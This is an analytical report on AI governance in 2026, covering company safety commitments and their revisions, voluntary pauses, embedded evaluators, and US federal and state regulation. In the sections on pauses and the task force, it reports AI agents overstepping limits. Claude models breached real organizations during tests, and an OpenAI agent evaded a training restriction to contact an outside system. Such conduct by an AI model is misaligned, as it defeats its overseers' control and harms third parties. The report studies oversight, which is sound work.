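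People who expect boards to cope can fairly say that OpenAI's board handled the dismissal badly. It gave the staff no evidence and warned Microsoft only moments before the announcement. A dismissal over a documented safety breach might have divided the employees instead of uniting them. But a better-prepared board would have faced the same financial pressure, which has since grown. By March 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, about ten times its valuation in the 2023 share sale.

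### A lawsuit that came too late

A court might hold a company to its mission when its board cannot. Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued in February 2024. He alleged that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, "stole a charity" and enriched themselves when OpenAI added a for-profit arm. He asked the court to make OpenAI pay more than $130 billion to its nonprofit, remove both men and undo the restructuring (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

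In May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person advisory jury decided unanimously in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims. California allows three years to bring claims about a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had known about the for-profit plan since at least 2017 and had pushed for one himself.

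The jury therefore never considered whether Altman and Brockman had breached their duty to the mission. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* describes testimony on that point from two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, who saw no problem with the for-profit arm OpenAI formed in partnership with Microsoft. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. The judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the date on which Musk knew enough to sue is a question of fact.

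OpenAI won, but the case did not establish that its leaders had kept their promises. It also showed how slow a lawsuit is as a check, since the verdict came seven years after OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019. The person who sued also owned a competing AI company, which let OpenAI's lawyers portray the case as an attempt at sabotage.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

When Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it said the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. Later versions kept the principle that if a model reached a dangerous level of capability, Anthropic would not continue without the safeguards it had set for that level.

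The 2024 version of the pledge already had an exception. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its requirements if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without comparable safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. It promised to admit this publicly and to press the US government for regulation.

Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, the company would consider delaying development only if it had a significant lead over competitors, as Semafor and Transformer reported at the time. Previously, a lack of safeguards was enough to require a pause, but now Anthropic could continue without them if it was level with its rivals. The company also promised regular reports on the risks of its models and a public plan of safety goals.

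One reason Anthropic gave was that if careful developers paused while others did not, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research. It also said that governments had not acted as it had hoped, that tests for dangerous capabilities often gave ambiguous results, and that the strictest security requirements were probably beyond what a single company could achieve.

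Gan's model supports the argument about pausing alone. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, and a promise to stop is most valuable when rivals are close behind. The new condition also depends on each company's estimate of its own position. If two developers are equally advanced, neither has a significant lead, so neither would stop under this rule.

The old pledge never visibly forced Anthropic to pause. The nearest test came in May 2025, when the company could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 would help people make chemical or biological weapons. It applied stricter safeguards and released the model on schedule. About a week earlier, it had narrowed the security standard it was about to apply, which no longer required protection against certain sophisticated insiders. The change left Anthropic with less to do to meet the standard.

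Anthropic changed its own rule, so this was not a breakdown, but a rule gives weak protection if the company that owns it can relax it before it becomes burdensome. Later, in November, Anthropic chose delays that no public commitment had required. The company may prefer to decide for itself when to show restraint rather than be bound by a rule, and in that case outsiders have to trust the people making the decision.

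### Did the companies keep their commitments?

One company's rewrite is weak evidence about the industry. Researchers have also compared companies' promises with their public records, judged how much the promises require, and counted the changes to them.

Starting in July 2023, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including commitments to outside testing and to protecting *model weights*, the files that make up a trained model. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored the companies on evidence the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

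A zero in this study means that a company disclosed no evidence of keeping the commitment, not that it broke it. Companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret, but outsiders cannot distinguish a company that protects its models quietly from one that does not protect them at all.

Safety frameworks are more detailed, though still vague about the hardest decisions. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) of the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have avoided much of the shortfall by using methods their competitors had already adopted.

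Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry while each company met its own. Stelling and colleagues scored only the documents, so a company might behave better or worse than its framework. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

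The most systematic evidence on weakened commitments is *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which traces 710 commitments through twelve revisions of safety frameworks. Zhu counts a change as material if it affects a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible person, strength, disclosure or consequence. About 75% of material changes to commitments already in the earlier version weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document.

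That figure leaves out 173 new commitments. Counting them as material changes too reduces the share of weakenings to about 48%. Neither percentage is weighted by importance, so dropping a promise to pause counts the same as dropping a promise to keep a list.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| OpenAI, beta to version 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
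| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 |

Zhu also measured how fully companies disclosed material changes in their own accounts of their revisions, using a lenient and a strict *silent revision rate*. The lenient rate is the share of material changes that the company does not mention in its account. The strict rate adds changes that it mentions only vaguely, for example by naming a group of commitments without explaining how they changed. In its account of version 3.0, Anthropic left out 27 of 86 changes and described another 31 vaguely, so its lenient rate is 31% and its strict rate is 67%. Across all the companies that published an account, the rates are 30% and 64%.

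By the strict measure, companies were silent about 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. In one case, Google DeepMind removed the example of a doubling from its threshold for AI that accelerates research, and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Zhu does not infer that the companies meant to hide anything, since the people who write a summary may just be enthusiastic about what is new. He proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy for five of its seven revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest.

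The study's main weakness is how it classified the changes. Claude models did the first round of coding and most of the later checks, and Zhu was the only human who classified the changes. Anthropic makes Claude, and its policy is among those studied. When other Claude models recoded a sample of fifty commitments, the main results changed by only a few points, but those models used the same codebook and may have made some of the same mistakes.

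Competition is an obvious explanation for the weakenings. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one developer relaxes its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow. The large revisions by Anthropic and OpenAI fit that argument, but Meta's revision and Google DeepMind's latest do not fit it well, although both companies face the same rivals. Some weakenings may also correct rules that the companies wrote before they knew much about the risks.

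### The pauses of 2026

AI companies tended to loosen their promises, but in the summer and autumn of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work that mattered to them. Several of these decisions involved *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does.

| What stopped | What prompted it | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy (August) | The Hugging Face break-in, and possibly a threshold in its framework | Two weeks |
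| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run | The same | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic's external cyber evaluations and riskier training environments (August) | Claude models' breaches of three organizations | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI's training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models (September) | An agent's unauthorized outside contact, and perhaps earlier incidents | No end date announced |
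| Public release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra (planned for October) | Poor results in internal tests | Indefinitely |
| Anthropic's use of new models to improve later ones (November) | Amodei's judgment | 14 days |

OpenAI's August pause is the most likely case of a rule set in advance having some effect. Under its 2025 framework, the company was to halt development of any model at the highest risk level, "Critical", until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its forthcoming GPT-6 Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. But OpenAI itself judged whether the rule applied, and Axios reported that month that the company would rewrite its safety rules. On 1 September, OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, with restrictions on its most dangerous cyber abilities.

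Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own Claude models had breached three real organizations during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be isolated. A month later, the company reported that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused some training environments. The breaches, rather than a threshold set in advance, appear to have prompted these steps.

In September, one of OpenAI's agents got past a restriction during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and, within days, paused most other work with its strongest models. The Press Trust of India traced the wider pause to this event, while the Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. In its November statement on superintelligence, OpenAI wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but it did not estimate the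 cost or say when work resumed.

OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is in some ways the best example of restraint, because the company apparently acted before the model could harm the public. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the planned release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests. But the decision concerned the model's release, and one too unreliable for customers could still speed up research inside the company.

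These stops are evidence against the claim that competition makes restraint impossible. Executives gave up weeks of work without knowing whether their rivals would do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, their best choice would have been to continue. The high-danger case in Fudenberg and Koh's model fits better, because a company in it can conclude after a frightening incident that constant racing is against its own interest.

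The known pauses are weaker evidence that governance works. Executives mostly paused in response to something that had already gone wrong. No regulator or court ordered them to stop, and they decided for themselves when to resume. The pauses were also short. A company with a lead of a few weeks can pause for two weeks and stay ahead, and no developer is yet known to have chosen to fall clearly behind.

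### Limits of self-reported restraint

Almost everything known about these pauses comes from the companies themselves or from unnamed people inside them. Outsiders cannot tell whether the computers sat idle or were used for other work. Without a public schedule, they also cannot tell whether a run was going to start later anyway. The announcements before November also lacked the legal backing that Anthropic's prospectus gave its later delay.

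The public also hears about only some of the decisions. If a safety lead asks for a pause and the chief executive refuses, the company has no reason to announce it. A company that accepts nearly every such request could therefore have the same record of announced pauses as one that rejects nine out of ten.

The published record may also leave out incidents. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November, and Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". He blamed a culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety. No court has tested these claims yet. If the number is roughly right, the published incidents are a small sample, mostly chosen by OpenAI.

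Outside investigators have had limited means of filling the gaps. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they spent six days in all at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the investigators themselves had acknowledged that the agents were less reliable than human researchers.

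### A resignation and a call to slow down

Some of the pressure for better oversight came from employees, a group of whom signed a letter in July 2026 on slowing AI development. In September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after three years working on pretraining there and at OpenAI. He said that neither company was acting responsibly and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". In an Indian Express op-ed, Sharma and Monalisa highlight his explanation that careful companies keep going because each concludes that it cannot slow down if a competitor will not. They object that the public should not have to depend on employees speaking out to learn that something is wrong.

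On 12 September, within days of Coxon's departure, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The timing suggests that staff influenced him, though he had discussed similar risks for years. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside the companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first, which was the easiest of the three because a company can admit evaluators without slowing down.

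Altman agreed the same day that the industry should pace itself and promised evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. Musk posted "Dario is right" without making a comparable commitment. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and noted that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

The replies left each company to set its own pace. OpenAI complained in November that it was making major safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Independent evaluators could help if they worked at every frontier developer and could publish results that rivals believed.

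### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside experts often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. An *embedded evaluator* works inside the company and can examine training, internal use and the staff's own monitoring. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the practice could achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

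Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, led to doubts about the evaluator's independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

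METR is a more independent choice. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. It also named SecureBio, which works on biological risks, as an evaluator. METR contradicted Anthropic in its report the next month, which suggests that the access was useful, though Anthropic redacted parts of the report and so kept control over what was published.

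In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for, in its words, "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, the dismissals could harm oversight even if they were justified, because evaluators need employees to tell them where to look.

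On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and the systems that monitor models | Sets its own priorities within agreed limits |
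| Transluce | OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar faults | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers; will publish some findings |

The fullest account of the terms is Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but he thinks the programme falls well short of what Altman promised in September. He also compares the role of Goodfire, which OpenAI had reportedly considered buying for more than $5 billion, to contract work.

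The main complaint is that assessors have limited access to OpenAI's employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This would discourage employees who want to report something without management knowing. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects its relationships with the assessors to deepen.

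The terms for publication are better. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe such limits an essential part of the agreement.

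The arrangement remains voluntary and depends on the public trusting the companies to police themselves. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) makes the same observation about the industry's broader efforts. An embedded evaluator can publish a damning report, but the company still decides whether to continue. If Apollo started work in November, its four months at OpenAI will end in March 2027. The arrangement will face a harder test if Apollo reports a serious fault in a model OpenAI already uses for its own research.

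## How governments have acted since 2025

A government can go further than an evaluator's damning report by ordering a company to stop and punishing it for refusing. The US government came closest to this in June 2026, when it barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. Most of its other demands that year had no law behind them, but companies complied with several of them anyway.

### Review before release

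President Donald Trump signed an executive order on frontier models at the start of June 2026. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a voluntary system in which the government examines these models before their public release. Fear of the models' hacking abilities seems to have prompted the order. An executive order instructs federal agencies and cannot oblige a private company to do anything unless it draws on a power that Congress has granted, so a developer could in theory decline the review.

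In practice the system came to resemble licensing. A Senate bill would require approval before any advanced model is released, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, think it would mostly formalize what the administration already does. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). By the end of June, any company that received such a request knew that the government had restricted Anthropic's models.

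Much of the work of reviewing AI models before release would fall to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which assesses OpenAI's plan for such reviews, warns that a review requirement would be effective only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every new model. Without enough staff, the agency would have to delay models it had no reason to distrust or approve models it had barely examined. The paper adds that government testers could be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry, since they would have only about five frontier developers to cover.

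### How Claude Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June. It was the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only selected users could access, but with more safeguards. Within days, people reported ways around those safeguards that could help hackers. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that the department gave the company 90 minutes to comply.

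The US government used export controls to restrict foreigners' access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for every customer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

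The government and Anthropic therefore share responsibility for the shutdown. The government never told Anthropic to cut off Americans, but a company can hardly check the nationality of all its users in an hour and a half, especially when many reach the model through other companies' software. Anthropic called the weakness narrow and complained that it had received no detailed written case for the order. According to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), Amodei had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

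The order probably rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The cybersecurity news site Heal Security reported in *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter and cited a section of that act on emerging technologies. Just Security pointed out at the time that the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis.

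The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. The requirement applies immediately, and the department does not have to invite public comment first, which it would have to do for an ordinary rule. It has often sent such letters to companies that sell chip-making equipment to China.

Lawyers disagree about whether the law covers what Anthropic was doing. Lawfare found the legal theory "facially plausible", since American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions the theory, because someone who types a question into Claude receives an answer, not the model, and the Commerce Department has said that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it.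 The objection seems good, but the department lifted the controls on 30 June, which left a court little time to consider it.

The government gained more from the settlement than it had from the order. It let Anthropic supply Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, then removed the remaining restrictions. Anthropic said it would give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release and assign research teams to the government's priorities. Bove notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which would have been hard while the government could switch off its products at any time.

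In less than three weeks, this episode moved effective authority over model release from Anthropic to the Commerce Department. It mostly did not affect Anthropic's internal research. The ban on foreign employees did apply inside the company, but it was based on citizenship, which has little to do with whether a model is safe to use for building its successor.

### An accord without penalties

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business. They promised four things:

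- controls that monitor models during training and use, and stop them from breaking into computer systems
- an internal team to check that those controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board to receive reports from both

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no regulator and sets no penalty, and it says only that turning the promises into law may make sense "over time".

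A broken promise could still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue a listed company that misleads them. Both would have a better case against a company that falsely claimed to have an auditor than against one that hired a weak auditor.

The accord may even create a legal risk for companies that comply with it. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the law firm Crowell & Moring warns that competitors who do this can violate antitrust law. Private plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI down. The accord cannot exempt its signatories from antitrust law, though Congress could pass an exemption for safety agreements.

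### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

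Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October. This started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. At its first meeting, the task force commissioned the president's science advisers to report on risks, but did not discuss new laws or rules.

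The task force's leaders nonetheless warned AI companies that late notification of incidents and inadequate fixes "will not be tolerated". They were responding to a report that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during the company's tests. Clayton said officials immediately told Anthropic to help the affected bodies repair their systems. He wants the public to see the government as "the cop on the beat", but in mid-October the task force was still only considering whether to make incident reports compulsory, according to MeriTalk (2026). The task force has no known power to fine anyone, though its members have some legal powers through their other jobs. Ferguson's commission, for instance, can demand documents.

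The task force's deadlines have a similar weakness. Hashim and colleagues write that the task force required developers to hire outside auditors by 31 December. In the milder White House statement, reprinted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies "agreed" on 3 December to hire an auditor and form an internal team by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January, when a board committee at each company "will aim" to meet. Nobody announced what would happen to a company that missed a deadline.

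The companies had 28 days to find an auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI could do so easily because they had already given evaluators access. A hurried choice may raise the same doubts about the auditor's independence as Anthropic's choice of Accenture did.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government has also pressured individual companies. The Defense Department disputed Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude and demanded access for "all lawful purposes". After talks failed in February 2026, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, The Hill reported. The department also labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk".

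Congress created that label to let the Pentagon keep out suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage. Anthropic was an American company that had openly refused to change its contract terms, and Lawfare calls the attempt to label it "legally dubious".

Each side has won a ruling in court. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked both the label and Trump's order because she thought the government was probably punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, which the department had made under a different procurement law. That kept Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts while the case continued. In July, HSF Kramer described the legal battle as still under way.

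The government could choose its suppliers, but it could not make Anthropic remove the limits. It also found Anthropic hard to do without. The president told government agencies in February to stop using Claude, but some of them received Mythos in late June.

Senator Adam Schiff wants Congress to set limits on the Pentagon's use of AI. His office's *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (2026) describes a June bill with rules for using AI in lethal strikes and domestic surveillance, including a clear chain of command. A law would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought AI from.

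### Nvidia's board and the president

Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train the most capable AI models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 as the board reportedly prepared to remove him. He had admitted to an affair with a woman who had worked for a major Nvidia customer and whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. On 17 November the board said it did not intend to bring him back. Trump and Vice President JD Vance then pressed the directors to reinstate him, and they had done so by 23 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives these dates.

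No law lets a president choose a private company's chief executive. Nvidia's directors had that formal authority and had already used it, but they gave way after pressure from the head of government. On the public record, this is a clear example of the overridden form of breakdown. OpenAI's board also gave way in 2023, to its staff and Microsoft.

Nvidia had an obvious reason to listen to the president, because the Commerce Department decides which of its chips it may sell to China. By May the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. But the directors had other reasons to change their minds, since the company lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after Huang left, and many shareholders presumably wanted him back. Without the directors' testimony, it is impossible to say how much the president's calls mattered. Senior Democratic senators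 have promised to find out why he intervened.

The demands on companies in 2026 compare as follows.

| Demand | Legal basis | What a company risked by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Submit models for review before release | The June order, which created a voluntary system | An export order, as Anthropic's case suggests |
| Cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export control law, though lawyers dispute whether it fits | Fines and prosecution |
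| Report incidents promptly to the federal government | No general federal duty; a few states have their own | The task force named no penalty |
| Hire an outside auditor by 31 December | The accord, which is voluntary | Bad publicity, and perhaps a claim of deception |
| Let the Pentagon use Claude for all lawful purposes | None that could compel it; procurement law for the label | Government contracts |
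| Reinstate Nvidia's chief executive | None | Nothing stated, but Nvidia needs export licences |

### Congress after the election

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Lau and colleagues put the seat counts at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new members take office in January 2027.

Trump can veto any bill Congress passes. Wiblin notes that overriding him would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted to override, 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives would have to join them. Passing the bill in the Senate normally takes 60 votes, which would require four Republicans and looks much easier. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has said he hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV.

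Wiblin describes ways for Congress to make progress despite the president's veto. It can attach measures to a bill that the president would find hard to reject, such as the annual defence bill, and he suggests using one to fund CAISI properly. The leaders of both parties in the House already support adding chip export restrictions to this year's defence bill. Senators can also hold up nominees, and committees can make company staff testify under oath about, for example, which models they are training and which embarrassing test results they left unpublished. Hearings don't need the president's signature, so the new majority can probably use them soonest.

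Democrats also disagree with one another. Senator John Hickenlooper wants a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee heads have lobbied against similar plans because they would lose influence over AI. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear agreement in early December on what a final law should include. Schumer convened a working group and met industry leaders three years ago, but Hickenlooper concedes there is now "a perception that we haven't done anything".

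### Who could block a model

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page proposal that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Seven weeks later they introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act, a pace that the LessWrong post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes as fast for Congress on any subject. Trahan has since revised the bill, but Obernolte has not yet endorsed the revision.

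Two stronger proposals followed in early December. One was Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the other was the SAFE AI Act, a draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The table also lists a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, and one that Anthropic drafted and sent to members of Congress.

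| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what grounds | Reach inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | The Commerce Secretary | The model seems unacceptably dangerous under government standards | Tests before internal use |
| MONITOR Act | The new regulator | It withholds the approval that every release needs | The approval concerns release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | The new regulator | The model is dangerous, though there are no binding federal standards | Disclosure and audits when AI helps build new models |
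| AI Kill Switch Act | The Homeland Security Department | A serious incident has occurred | Covers only systems offered to outsiders |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | A near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage | Can block use as well as release |

The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most power. Government evaluators would work inside companies, whereas MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on private verifiers. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models improve or how many resources go into building them, and it could require "meaningful human oversight" of the work. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

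They also identify the draft's main weakness, which is that most of its measures would start 18 months after the bill became law, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the delayed measures would start in September 2028. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubled every four months, as in the earlier calculation, it would grow about 23-fold in those 18 months.

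Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not cover that incident, which began in an internal test of a model OpenAI had not released. The bill applies to systems that a company offers to others, and to incidents outside structured testing. A company that defied an emergency order under the bill could owe $20 million a day.

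Anthropic's draft is the hardest for a government to abuse. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), to suspend a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge in Washington that the model poses a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model. After the Pentagon dispute and the Fable 5 order, Anthropic had good reason to want such limits, but it would also benefit from them when the government was right to seek a suspension.

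The proposals differ most in ambiguous cases. Suppose again that a safety lead is worried by inconclusive test results, and the chief executive wants to use the model for research anyway. Under the SAFE AI Act, a government evaluator could see the same results and take them to the Commerce Secretary. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would need to show a judge that a catastrophe was foreseeable, and inconclusive results would probably not be enough. Under the kill-switch bill, the company could start the research, because it has not offered the model to anyone.

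### What the states require

US states have passed AI laws while Congress has debated them. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says the law fills a void left by Congress. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties with a shorter reporting deadline. Illinois has gone further by requiring safety audits, and California created a process for validating AI auditors in autumn 2026.

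These laws mostly work through disclosure. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that California's law gives officials no emergency power if they learn that a catastrophe is imminent. A state official who read an alarming report could publicize it or sue over a breach of the law, but could not themselves order the company to stop.

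The definitions also leave out some near misses. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the California and New York laws with the June draft in Congress. The state laws generally count an event as a critical safety incident only if it causes actual harm, such as injury or loss of property, except when a model deceives its developer to evade control. The federal draft did not require actual harm, but it left out this kind of deception, which may be the more useful warning sign.

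In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Lieu's office replied that only Congress can set a national framework that overrides state law. This is broadly right, since a president cannot repeal state statutes. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that states kept enacting AI laws anyway. Some of the effort to stop regulation may have helped it. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* makes this argument about the Illinois bill, which passed after opponents had spent a year blocking federal rules.

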